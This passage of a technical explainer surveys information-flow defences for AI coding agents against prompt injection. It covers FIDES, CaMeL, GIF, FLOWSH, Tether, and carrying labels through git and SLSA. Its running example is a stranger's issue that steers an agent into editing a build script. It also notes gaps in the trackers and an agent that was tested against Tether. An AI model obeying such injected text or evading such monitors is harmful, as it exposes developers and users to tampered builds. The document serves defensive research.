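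A tool call can therefore be trusted while one of its arguments is not. A policy for sending messages, for example, might require a trusted choice of recipient but allow untrusted text. Files need a stricter rule. If the agent uses a variable to insert the stranger's suggestion into the build script, the script must be labeled U, because the build system will execute the suggestion even though the main model never processed it.

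FIDES can also restrict the second model's answers to yes or no, or to a fixed list. It records the restriction in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted text. In the story, the main model could ask which existing setting in the build script the issue is about, receive one name from the list, and write the edit itself. The stranger could still steer the agent to the wrong setting but could not supply a line of the script. Whether this edit should count as T depends on the policy. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack, but that is a judgement about risk and cannot be proved from the labels.

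FIDES's guarantees depend on correct labels and a suitable policy. Given these, ordinary code checks each call, and no wording in the text can get a forbidden call through. Costa and colleagues define the formal property for confidentiality, which they call explicit secrecy. If the same sequence of tool calls runs from two starting states that differ only in their secrets, the public results must be identical. The property doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of calls. Covering that too would essentially mean forbidding any call with a public effect once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets. FIDES also doesn't guarantee the quality of the second model's answers, and hostile text can make that model return an empty or misleading summary.

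### How many tasks FIDES could complete

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They compared it with a basic agent that reads everything directly. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with and without policy checks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks in separate runs. The attack counts exclude cases that, in the researchers' judgment, the benchmark scored wrongly.

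| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack even for the basic agent. Hiding untrusted text mainly lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. With the checks on, the basic agent's average completion rate across the four environments fell from about 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the basic agent under the same checks. With the checks off, FIDES still trailed the basic agent, but o1 narrowed the gap to 6.3%. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably handle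 the variables better.

A better model still cannot complete the tasks that the policy is designed to block, though. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted (U), so the policy blocks the payment. A request to do what a bug report suggests has the same form.

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data, as when an agent is asked to send the three latest emails to a colleague. If the right calls depend on the contents, the task is data dependent. In AgentDojo, only 5% of the office tasks were data dependent, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks. AgentDojo has no coding environment, but most debugging is surely data dependent, since the agent has to see the code and the error before it can choose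 an edit. The AgentDojo results are therefore a weak guide to how much FIDES would help a coding agent.

The starting labels also favoured the defence, because the researchers based them on known attacks and a developer doesn't have a list of future ones. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it.

An agent can make a poorly supported decision even when its context is trusted, as happened in one banking run. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions, so the model saw only amounts and dates. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without opening the descriptions. The context was still labeled T, and the policy allowed the change. An influence label would also mark a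 build script as trusted if the agent wrote it on equally little evidence.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which also separates planning from handling untrusted data. According to Costa and colleagues, its planner writes the plan as code and uses ideas similar to the Dual LLM pattern. As with FIDES, the software can then track labels and apply fixed policies without relying on a model's judgement.

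If the agent completes its plan before any untrusted data arrives, an outsider cannot add steps to it. An outsider can still affect the values that the plan handles, so any file that receives such a value has to be labeled U. Planning first suits tasks whose steps don't depend on the data, such as copying the open issues into a weekly report. For the broken build, the agent would have to decide in advance what to do with an issue that nobody has read yet. It could plan to collect the stranger's suggestion for the developer to look at, but a person or model that has seen the suggestion would have to choose the edit.

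### Estimating which inputs mattered

Other researchers let the main model read everything and then try to find out which inputs affected the output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, keep only the labels of the inputs that were influential. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Find a subset of the messages that is enough to produce a similar response.
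2. Generate the response again from this subset alone.
3. Label the new response with the join of the labels in the subset.

For the unrelated change to the test, the method might drop the stranger's issue as unnecessary and produce an edit labeled T. For the build script, the issue would probably stay in the subset, so the script would still be labeled U.

The choice of subset is an estimate, but the second run makes the label more reliable than the estimate alone, because the model cannot copy or obey text that is no longer in its input. A badly chosen subset mainly makes the response worse. A small gap remains because the untrusted text was present during the selection and could affect which messages were kept. Siddiqui and colleagues tested two ways to find influential inputs, one based on retrieving relevant text and the other on a language model that looks up similar examples. In their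 agent experiments, their method improved on asking the model to predict the label in more than 85% of cases. That figure compares the method with a weak alternative and does not give the rate of wrong labels.

RTBAS, another system from 2025, makes a similar estimate before the model's next output. It uses either a second model as a judge or the main model's attention scores, internal weights that show how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. It then removes from the context any inputs with more restrictive labels that it predicts will not matter. The prediction may be wrong, but here too the removal guarantees that the removed text cannot directly affect the output.

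Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University replace attention with geometric information flow (GIF), a measure from information theory. GIF measures how much the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word) shift when a passage of the input changes very slightly. A larger shift means a larger flow from that passage.

More exactly, a model represents each passage as a list of numbers. Let *u* be a small random change to these numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ, and let *Y* be the next token. The flow from the passage is the mutual information *I*(*u*; *Y*), which measures how much an observer of *Y* learns about *u*. Computing it exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues use a simpler approximation near the actual prompt:

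- *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ
- *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*FWJ*
- score = ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*), where *I* is the identity matrix

Here *p* lists the probabilities of the possible next tokens, *J* describes how the model's last internal state responds to small changes in the passage, and *W* converts this state into one number per token, from which *p* is computed. Štorek and colleagues prove that, if the model responds smoothly near the prompt, the true flow is at most the score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. They checked the proof in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

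The theorem covers only tiny changes to the existing text. A developer wants to know whether the agent would have written the same line without the issue, and removing the issue is a large change. If a planted instruction makes the model almost certain of its next token, one entry of *p* is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Then *F* is close to zero, and so is the score of every passage, including the planted instruction, even though removing it could change the line. Ranking the passages avoids part of this problem, because *F* is the same for all of them, but a fixed threshold for calling a file trusted would be unsafe.

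The working system also estimates the sum of the diagonal entries of *M* from a few random probes, so the result falls within a chosen margin only with a chosen probability. It then shows the highest-ranked passages to a language model that allows or denies the action, so there is no guarantee that persuasive text won't sway the final decision.

GIF did well in tests at finding suspicious passages. Štorek and colleagues measured how well the top-ranked tokens distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On AgentDojo, averaged over six models, GIF scored 0.75 with the top five tokens and 0.91 with the top fifty. Their reconstruction of RTBAS's attention method scored 0.56 and 0.84. They did not include RTBAS's optional judge, so the comparison may understate RTBAS's performance. When GIF selected the evidence, the deciding model performed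 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as when it read the whole session. On the two prompt-injection benchmarks, it needed only 27% to 37% as many tokens.

Computing the scores requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not give users of their main models. Štorek and colleagues found that a much smaller open model could stand in for the two larger open models they tried, changing a standard measure of detection quality by at most 0.7 points. None of the benchmarks tests files that a tool executes later. GIF is currently better suited to showing a reviewer which passages of a build script to examine than to deciding that the script is T.

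### FIDES in Microsoft's products

In 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework as an experimental feature for Python programs. By default, the framework hides untrusted tool results in variables, as the original research system did. If a developer turns this off, the main model reads the raw text and the context becomes U. Developers declare for each tool whether it may run in an untrusted context. If a call breaks the policy, the framework can block it or ask the user. A trial setting tracks the labels without blocking anything, so a team can see how often calls break the policy before enforcing it.

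Microsoft also worked with GitHub on experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal. The agent updates a context label after every tool result and attaches it to the next tool call. So far, its policies cover only selected tools from GitHub's own server.

Microsoft's main example for Agent Framework resembles the build-script story. An agent sorts a software project's issues, and its file-writing tool is blocked in an untrusted context, so after the agent has read a public issue directly, it cannot edit any file unless the user approves. This rule would stop the edit to the build script and prompt the developer for approval four days before the build. However, the example's file-reading tool labels every file in the repository T. If the developer approves the edit, the next session that opens the build script will treat all of it as trusted, including whatever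 the stranger contributed.

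## Tracking labels through commands, files and sessions

A later session can treat the edited build script as untrusted only if software stores the label with the file and passes it on to whatever reads the file. Following a label through commands is harder than following it through a conversation, because one command can start hundreds of programs. Operating-system researchers worked on this problem long before coding agents existed. Their usual approach is to monitor programs as they run instead of predicting what they will do.

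### LOMAC, Flume and HiStar

LOMAC applied Biba's low-water-mark policy to ordinary Linux computers. Fraser (2001), in *LOMAC*, describes two levels. The high level contains the operating system's own programs and settings, and the low level contains users' files and everything that arrives from the network. The rules are short:

- A new process, which is a running copy of a program, starts at the level of the process that started it.
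- When a high process reads a low file or receives data from the network, LOMAC demotes it to low.
- A low process cannot change high files or send signals to high processes.
- LOMAC never raises a process's level.

If T stands for high and U for low, a process with label *p* that reads a file with label *f* continues with the label *p* ⊔ *f*. According to Fraser's mailing-list post *LWM*, a process's label also drops when it reads untrusted data through a pipe, which feeds one program's output into another. LOMAC demotes the process even if the data is harmless, because it cannot distinguish a program that still works properly from one that hostile data has taken over. DragonFly BSD's manual page *mac lomac.4* describes a later version for BSD systems, in which a program can start at a lower level and keep the ability to return to a higher one.

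LOMAC uses 25 built-in rules to set a file's level from its path, and the level never changes. Files in ordinary users' home folders are low, so the build script in the story would have been low before the stranger wrote the issue, and the agent's edit would not have changed its level. The levels therefore would not help the developer decide which files within the project to trust. LOMAC would stop the build from changing the operating system, but not from damaging the developer's other files or sending the developer's credentials to a server.

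Users hardly noticed the two levels. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on a colleague's workstation and forgot to mention it. The colleague, who was using the computer only lightly, did not find out for 11 days. An earlier version with three levels was more intrusive. Users had to run separate text editors for middle-level and lowest-level files, presumably because an editor that had opened a lowest-level file could no longer save a middle-level one. An agent that works on trusted and untrusted files in the same session has much the same problem.

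Compilers and other programs that depend on temporary files also could not run at the high level, because every file in the shared temporary folder was labeled low. Fraser considered giving each temporary file the level of the process that created it, but had not implemented this.

Two later research systems, Flume and HiStar, dropped automatic demotion. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes Flume, which runs on top of Linux or OpenBSD. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2011) describes HiStar, a complete operating system with a label on every object in its kernel. In both systems, a running program's label changes only when the program asks for the change. If a program that needs high integrity tries to read a low-integrity file, the system refuses. Automatic changes can leak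 secrets, because one program can control whether a second program's label changes, and a third can observe the result. Both systems also fix a file's label when a program creates the file, so an agent that had read the stranger's issue could not edit a trusted build script. Flume lets people keep their existing operating system, but its security depends on all of that system's code. HiStar has a much smaller kernel and saves its whole state, including the labels, in snapshots that it restores after a restart, but its users have to change operating systems.

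### How FLOWSH labels a command

FLOWSH, the shell that Kim and colleagues built for agents, returns to automatic changes. It works out a label for each command from what the command read, so neither the model nor the build system has to declare anything in advance. Flume may refuse to let a program read a secret file merely because the program has a public network connection open. FLOWSH allows the read and waits to see whether the program uses the connection. Handling a command takes six steps:

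1. The harness passes the command to FLOWSH together with the context label. If the agent has used a variable to insert text that the model has not seen, as in FIDES, the harness also passes a label for the arguments.
2. FLOWSH starts the command in a new sandbox. Inside it, the command can use only files that FLOWSH monitors and a network proxy, a program that relays its connections. The command cannot communicate with other programs on the computer.
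3. A monitor in the Linux kernel records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading or executes.
4. When one of these programs connects to a server, the proxy identifies the server, and FLOWSH adds the server's label before any data arrives.
5. When the command ends, FLOWSH joins all these labels and gives the result to the command's printed output and to every file the command created or changed.
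6. If the policy allows the changes, FLOWSH applies them to the real files and saves the labels on disk.

For a command *c*, the label is:

ℓ(*c*) = *C* ⊔ *A* ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(*e*)

Here *C* is the context label and *A* is the label of the arguments. The large joins cover every file *f* that the command accessed and every endpoint (server) *e* that it contacted. If the command changes a file that already has a label, the file's new label is the join of its old label and ℓ(*c*).

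The monitor identifies each file by its inode, the filesystem's internal record of the file, which is the same whichever path a program uses. FLOWSH stores the label in an extended attribute, a small named field that Linux can keep with an inode. Two names for the same file therefore share one label, which avoids the mismatch between names and objects that Commey found in path rules. The label also survives a restart of the computer. A sandboxed command cannot forge a label because FLOWSH discards any label the command writes.

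File names can also carry an outsider's text. If an agent names a file after a phrase in the stranger's issue, a later command can read the phrase by listing the folder, without opening the file. FLOWSH therefore keeps a separate label on each folder for the names in it, and the monitor records when a program lists the folder.

A large build can open files faster than FLOWSH reads the monitor's records. The records go into a 64 MiB buffer. When the buffer is three-quarters full, FLOWSH pauses the command until the buffer is down to a quarter full. If a record is still lost, FLOWSH assumes the command may have read any file and gives the command the most restrictive label. A lost record can therefore cause a needless question, but it cannot make an untrusted file look trusted.

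A harness's own editing tool bypasses the shell, so editing the build script with it would leave the script's label unchanged. Kim and colleagues provide a library that the harness's file tools in their prototype use to update the same stored labels.

### The build script over two sessions

Suppose the project's files, the compiler and its libraries start as T, and the build downloads nothing. Four days after the repair, the developer asks an agent in a new session to run the build.

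| Session | Step | Labels that FLOWSH or the harness joins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer asks for a repair | Request T | Context T |
| 1 | The agent prints the build script | Context T, script T | Context T |
| 1 | The agent reads the stranger's issue | Context T, issue U | Context U |
| 1 | The agent edits the build script | Context U, script T | Script U, saved on disk |
| 2 | The developer starts a new session | Request T | Context T, script still U |
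| 2 | The agent runs the build | Context T, compiler and source files T, script U | Program, other output files and build log U |
| 2 | The agent reads the build log | Context T, log U | Context U |
| 2 | The agent edits a test | Context U, test T | Test U |

The new session has no record of the stranger until the build reads the script. Everything the build produces after that is labeled U, including the finished program. This is correct, because the stranger may have influenced the program. Without a stored label, FLOWSH would give the script the same default label as files that no outsider had touched.

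The test's U label may be an example of the over-tainting that every context label causes. Keeping the build log in a variable would prevent this only if the agent did not need to know why the build failed.

In the original story, however, the developer runs the build in an ordinary terminal. The script still has its U label, but the build system does not check for it and FLOWSH is not monitoring the command. FLOWSH also does not label the program that the build creates. The stored label would help only if the developer ran the build through FLOWSH or the build system checked the label itself.

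Programs outside the sandbox can also change labels, because Kim and colleagues trust the rest of the user's computer. Some may remove a label by accident, such as an editor that saves its work as a new file and then moves it over the old one. The new file has a different inode, so unless the editor copies the extended attributes, the label is lost and FLOWSH goes back to the default.

FLOWSH is deliberately cautious, so it over-taints. It counts a file as read if a program opens it for reading, even if the program never reads the contents. It also joins every input's label into every output's label and ignores the order of reads and writes. If a command writes a report and then opens the untrusted script, the report becomes U although the script cannot have influenced it. A search through the whole project is probably the most common problem. It opens the build script along with every other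 file, so its results are U even if every match is in trusted code. In tests, FLOWSH still needed far fewer approvals than a sandbox that required approval for every command.

### Tether: copying without reading

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to avoid some of this over-tainting. Tether also runs each command in a sandbox, but it records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or use the network. Its Isolate component translates these calls into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. A monitor written in Lean then updates the labels and applies the policy.

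Isolate keeps a list of the files that each process has read and passes the list to any process that receives data from that process. When a process writes to a file, Isolate treats the action as a plain write if the list is empty, a copy if it contains one file, and a concatenation of those files if it contains several. When a process prints to the terminal, Isolate infers that the agent has read every file on the list, because the harness will show the printed text to the model.

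If *C* is the context label and σ(*f*) is the label on the contents of file *f*, three of Tether's rules are:

- **read(*f*)**: *C* becomes *C* ⊔ σ(*f*). The agent's context takes on the label of what the agent has read.
- **write(*f*)**: σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ *C*. The file takes on the label of the agent's context.
- **copy(*a*, *b*)**: σ(*b*) becomes σ(*a*) ⊔ loc(*b*), where loc(*b*) is a label on the location of *b*'s folder. *C* does not change.

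Suppose an agent in a trusted context copies the untrusted build script to a backup folder. Tether labels the backup U and leaves the context at T, because the model has not seen any of the script. FLOWSH would also label the backup U, but it would give the same label to the command's printed output, even if the command printed nothing. The harness would then have to hide the output or raise the context label.

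The copy rule also replaces the destination's old label. If the agent overwrites the untrusted script with a trusted backup, Tether labels the script T again. FLOWSH joins the old and new labels, so the script stays U even though none of the untrusted text remains.

However, the copy rule can also make a label too low, because it leaves out *C*. After reading the stranger's issue, an agent might replace the build script with an older version from a trusted folder. Every line would come from the developer, but the stranger might have influenced which version the agent chose, and the script's label would still be T.

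The problem is more serious for ordinary edits, because an editing command may combine the old script with new text that the model put in the command itself. Isolate's list contains only the old script, so the published rules would apparently treat the edit as a copy or concatenation of trusted data and lose the new text's label. One rule in Sistla and colleagues' benchmark policy includes *C* when it checks copies into files marked as sensitive or secret, but the label that Tether records afterwards does not include it. A safer version could apply the copy rule only to programs known to copy files unchanged and add *C* for all others. FLOWSH avoids the problem because its formula always includes the context label.

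Tether also records which program made each write and which program started it, so a policy can let a package manager update its own files but block the same change from a script that the agent wrote. An authorship label needs this information, but Tether uses it only for the policy check, and it does not affect the file's label. A reviewer who opened the build script four days later could not tell from the label which program had changed it.

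Keeping labels between sessions is a larger problem. Kim and colleagues point out that Tether keeps its labels in the monitor's own data, and that its description does not explain how they would survive into another session. ActPlane, built by Zheng and colleagues, keeps its labels in the kernel, and its description does not explain this either. If the labels were lost between the two sessions in the table, the script would return to its initial label, T, and the build would look trusted. Tether's rules would allow it to save labels with the files, as FLOWSH does.

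### How finely to track

FLOWSH gives one label to a whole command, while Tether follows each process separately. Suppose a build compiles 200 source files, each in its own process, and then combines the results into one program. If one source file is U, FLOWSH labels all 201 output files U. A system that follows each process would label only two of them U, the compiled version of that file and the finished program.

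If the build script is U and the source files are T, tracking by process gains nothing. Every compiler process gets its instructions from the script, so all 201 output files are U under either system. Tracking by process therefore helps most with ordinary source code and least with the files that control the build.

Software could also label parts of a file. FLOWSH gives each file a single label, so if an agent changes one line of a 300-line build script after reading the stranger's issue, the whole script becomes U. Labeling each line would show a reviewer which lines to check, but comparing the script with its last trusted version would show much the same thing. The build's label would not change, because the build executes the whole script.

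The finest tracking follows individual values inside a running program. *Laminar* explains that systems built into a programming language can do this, but they guarantee nothing about files and network connections. Systems built into the operating system control files and connections but are inefficient at following data inside a program. Laminar combines the two for programs whose developers write their security rules into the code. A build, however, runs compilers, shells and other tools written in many languages, and adapting all of them would be a huge task. Kim and colleagues decided against tracking inside programs because of the extra work and slower execution.

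### What the trackers do not see

Data can move between programs in many ways besides files and network connections. For example, two programs can share memory, or a program can map a file into its memory and write to it without making a system call each time. A tracker can follow each of these channels, block it, or allow it untracked.

| System | Channels it blocks or treats cautiously | Channels it leaves untracked |
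|---|---|---|
| LOMAC | Treats all network data as low | Changes to files mapped into memory, shared memory, message queues, semaphores |
| Flume | Treats a program with a channel it does not understand as connected to the outside world | Signals sent through timing |
| HiStar | Keeps nearly everything that programs can access in labeled objects | Signals sent through timing |
| FLOWSH | Blocks communication with programs outside the sandbox, processes that outlast a command, and network traffic that does not go through the proxy | Commands that the user runs outside FLOWSH |
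| Tether | Blocks shared memory and a fast interface for reading and writing files | Processes that outlast a command and the contents of databases, unless the policy blocks them |

Open channels matter most for LOMAC, because a demoted process could still use some of them to change trusted files. Timing signals mainly threaten secrets, since using them to add a line to a build script would be awkward.

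Blocking a channel prevents some legitimate work. FLOWSH ends every process that a command started as soon as the command finishes, so an agent cannot leave a test server running for its next command. This restriction caused 21 of the 86 failed runs in one of Kim and colleagues' experiments. Tether can let such a process continue, but it stops tracing when the main command ends. A background tool that rebuilds the project after each change would then read and write files without Tether updating their labels. Sistla and colleagues suggest monitoring the whole container from the kernel in future.

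Both systems can also miss untrusted influence that prevents an action. If an untrusted setting causes a command to skip an update to a trusted file, the file keeps its label T because the command never wrote to it, even though the file would have been different without the setting. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that watching a single run cannot rule out such effects, because that would require comparing the run with others that might have occurred.

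### Testing Tether's inference

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove that Tether's policy rules behave as intended, but the proofs take the abstract actions as given. If Isolate misses a copy, the monitor gets no report of it, and the destination's label may be too low. Linux offers many ways to copy a file, and Isolate has to recognize all of them.

To look for mistakes, the researchers used fuzzing, which means testing a program with many randomly generated cases. Each test has five steps:

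1. A generator creates a few labeled files and a random plan for moving data between them. For example, it may combine two files into a third and then copy the third to a fourth.
2. It translates the plan directly into abstract actions. The monitor processes these to give the expected labels and the expected decision to allow or deny the last action.
3. It also turns the plan into a real script. For each movement of data, it picks a method at random, such as an ordinary copying program, a chain of programs connected by pipes, or a direct transfer inside the kernel.
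4. Isolate runs the script and infers the abstract actions from its system calls, and the monitor processes those as well.
5. The test compares the two sets of labels and the two decisions. A difference points to a mistake in Isolate.

The decisions are informative only if the policy depends on the labels. The plan therefore ends with an action that the policy restricts, such as uploading the last file or copying it over a protected one. If Isolate lost an untrusted label along the way, the monitor would allow a copy that it should have denied.

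The researchers found and fixed several gaps through fuzzing and a separate test in which an AI agent tried to get past Tether. One gap was a failure to track hard links, which are additional names for the same file. Fuzzing can find only mistakes that involve methods the generator can use. It also cannot find errors in the rules, because the monitor applies the same rules to both versions of the plan. If the copy rule wrongly omits the context label, the expected and observed labels will both be too low, and the test will pass.

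## Keeping labels when files pass through version control and build servers

FLOWSH stores a file's label in the file's extended attributes, so the label survives a restart of the computer. Git records a file's contents, its name and whether it is executable, but it ignores extended attributes, so the label is left out of a commit. When the developer in the story commits the repaired build script, the commit contains the line that the stranger influenced without the script's U label.

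The label can disappear even if the script never leaves the developer's computer. When git switches branches, it replaces the files that differ with new ones, which have no attributes. Running git through FLOWSH would preserve the U but spread it widely. Under the rules Kim and colleagues describe, committing an untrusted script would also label the index, git's list of tracked files, as U. Most later git commands read the index, so their output would be U as well.

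### From commit to release

| Step | Does the extended attribute survive? | What could carry the label instead |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | No | A record attached to the commit, or a statement about the file's contents |
| Push | No, the commit does not contain it | The same record, if the client also sends it |
| Clone | No, git creates new files | The same record, if the client also fetches it |
| Archive | Not if git makes the archive, otherwise it depends on the program and its options | A statement about the archive or each file in it |
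| Container image | Sometimes, but a file from a fresh clone has no attribute to preserve | A statement about the image |
| CI job | No, the job normally starts with a clone | Statements that the build server looks up |
| Release | No, the released program is a new file | A statement from the build server that links the program to its source |

Many projects start a CI job for every proposed change, so the build server may execute the script before anyone has reviewed it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how flaws from autonomous agents in general can reach shared systems before review if people check only the finished pull request (a proposed change awaiting review). The label therefore has to arrive with the push, because adding it at merge would be too late.

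### A signed statement about the contents

The simplest portable label is an entry in a list stored with the project's files. Git copies the list like any other file. However, an agent that can edit the build script can probably edit the list too, and an entry becomes wrong when somebody changes a file without updating the list.

A signed statement about a cryptographic hash avoids both problems. The hash is a short number that a program computes from a file's bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a modern method, so the hash identifies the exact contents. Labeling a file *f* takes four steps:

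1. The signer computes the hash *h*(*f*).
2. The signer writes a statement *s* that contains *h*(*f*) and the label.
3. The signer uses a private key *k* to compute a signature σ = Sign(*k*, *s*), and publishes *s* and σ.
4. Anyone who later receives a file *g* checks that *h*(*g*) = *h*(*f*) and verifies σ with the matching public key.

The statement still applies if somebody copies or renames the file, which happens often with agents' configuration files. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found that 10.1% of the configuration files in 10,008 public repositories were exact copies of files in other, independent repositories. In about three-quarters of the pairs of copies, the two files belonged to different organizations. A hash would identify an exact copy anywhere, but the new owner would still have to decide whether to trust the original signer.

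Adding a single space to a file changes its hash and breaks the match, as does git's optional conversion of line endings between operating systems. A statement about the build script does not cover the other files the script calls, which often changed without the script changing in Hossen's study. A statement about the whole revision (a snapshot of all the project's files) would cover them, but not anything the build downloads.

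It is safer for software to treat every file as U unless a valid statement marks it T. If a missing statement meant T, anyone could make the script trusted by deleting its U statement, and the script would also become trusted in any clone that failed to fetch the statements. A project could begin by signing one statement that marks its whole existing revision T, with the same risk as any other starting label of T.

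In-toto, an open framework for recording how people and programs produce software, has a common format for such statements, which it calls attestations. Each has a subject, which includes the hash, and a predicate, which holds the claim. Software uses a type field to interpret the predicate. In an example from SLSA, the subject is a git commit and the predicate records who checked it, when, under which policy and with what result. A predicate for integrity labels could contain the label and the sources behind it, such as the agent session and the stranger's issue.

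### What the SLSA levels prove

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software from tampering between its source code and its users. Version 1.2, which SLSA published in November 2025, added a source track to the existing build track:

| Level | Source track | Build track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control | An attestation describes how somebody built the package |
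| 2 | The hosting platform preserves the history and issues attestations about each revision | A hosted build service signs the attestation |
| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organization's rules on chosen branches | The build service has stronger protection against tampering |
| 4 | Two trusted people review every change to protected branches | No such level |

Two more tracks, for the build environment and for dependencies, were still drafts in late November 2026, according to SLSA's *Current activities*.

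Suppose the developer's project meets level 3 on both tracks. The platform attests that the developer pushed the revision with the edited script and that the project's rules were in force. The build service attests that it built the program from that revision. Both attestations are true, but neither mentions the stranger. They establish who produced the revision and the program, and by what process, which would help if somebody replaced the script after the push. SLSA explicitly does not cover code quality or organizations that intentionally produce malicious software.

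SLSA levels also combine differently from integrity labels. A package's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, whereas a join would label the package U if any dependency were labeled U. A program can therefore be at build level 3 and still be labeled U, so a build server that needs both kinds of assurance has to check both the level and the label.

Source level 4 comes closest to requiring that someone read the script, but it does not treat an agent as a separate author. SLSA's *Source* accepts a change if the uploader and the reviewer are two different trusted people. If the agent pushes with the developer's account, the platform will count the developer as the uploader, so one colleague's review meets the requirement even if the developer never read the script. An organization can also exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, from review.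 SLSA's definition requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows instructions in public issues fits the purpose of that definition poorly, even if its own code is secure.

An organization can add its own properties to a source summary attestation, so it could define one that the platform includes whenever every build file in a revision is T. But the summary describes the whole revision, so a single U build file would leave all the others without the property. SLSA lets each platform choose the format of its more detailed attestations. A platform could put file labels there, but software written for another platform might not understand them. Platforms may also make no claims about revisions on unprotected branches, where an agent's work usually waits for review and CI jobs often run.

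### Records of AI authorship

Several schemes record which changes came from an AI system. These records are something like authorship labels, though most of the schemes' designers intended them for tracing code, not as a security check.

The Linux kernel project tried the simplest kind of record, a commit trailer (a line of text at the end of a commit message). It asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the model version. The rule first appeared with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the tag to "LLM" and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. In the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, a participant wrote that nobody could enforce the rule,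 because contributors can deny using a model and there is no definite proof.

Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reported that the maintainers dropped the requirement to declare AI-generated code on October 8. They still want to know how contributors made a patch. An LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) suggests putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Git does not normally store the cover letter with each commit, so a later clone may not include it. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* now makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and forbids agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" tag, but the tag is plain text that anyone can type. This policy suits a project whose maintainers read incoming patches, but it gives a build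 server nothing reliable to check.

Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, automatically records which lines agents wrote. After each edit or command by a supported agent, it compares the files with their previous state and marks the changed lines as the agent's. When the developer commits, Git AI stores the line numbers in a git note, a piece of text attached to a commit without changing it. Rebasing or squashing creates new commits with new hashes, so Git AI copies the notes to them, usually within a tenth of a second. Its known gaps include files moved with `git mv` and merges made on a hosting platform's website.

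Git AI attributes edits made between agent runs to the developer. If an unsupported agent changed the build script, the tool would presumably attribute the agent's lines to the developer. This mistake is unsafe because the missing record makes the script look more trustworthy. Someone with permission to update the project's git notes could also rewrite them, since they are unsigned by default.

*Agent Trace* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, proposes a common format for records that mark ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The specification was still at version 0.1.0 in late November 2026, ten months after its publication. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's technology guide, reported early interest from teams in April. Cursor's specification does not define where tools should store the records or how they should handle merges.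 The format has no signature field, so anyone who can write to the storage can change a record. It allows a hash for each range, but Cursor's examples use MurmurHash3, which is fast and helps find moved code but does not resist deliberate collisions.

Another open-source tool, agentdiff, records the agent's name, the model, an excerpt from the prompt and the line ranges, and signs each record. Changes to an existing record can then be detected, as long as the signing key is safe. Signing does not stop somebody from using an agent that agentdiff does not monitor.

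None of these schemes directly records whether the agent read untrusted text. Git AI and Agent Trace can link lines to the session that produced them, and a reviewer might find the stranger's issue in that session. Git AI stores sessions outside the repository, so a build server may be unable to open them.

### A script with two authors

Suppose an agent writes a 200-line script, and the developer then changes 5 lines by hand. Meanwhile, a colleague changes 20 other lines on a separate branch. Under an authorship policy, the labels develop as follows:

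| Version of the script | Lines labeled U | Lines labeled T | Whole-file label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's original | 200 | 0 | U |
| The developer's branch | 195 | 5 | U |
| The colleague's branch | 180 | 20 | U |
| After the merge | 175 | 25 | U |

The whole-file label is the join of the line labels, so it stays U until people have replaced or reviewed every line from the agent. A developer who edits 5 lines may not have read the other 195. If both branches had changed the same line, it would get the label of whoever wrote the final version to resolve the conflict. The merged script also has new contents, so a signed statement about either branch no longer matches it. Software has to work out the label again from both versions and sign a new statement.

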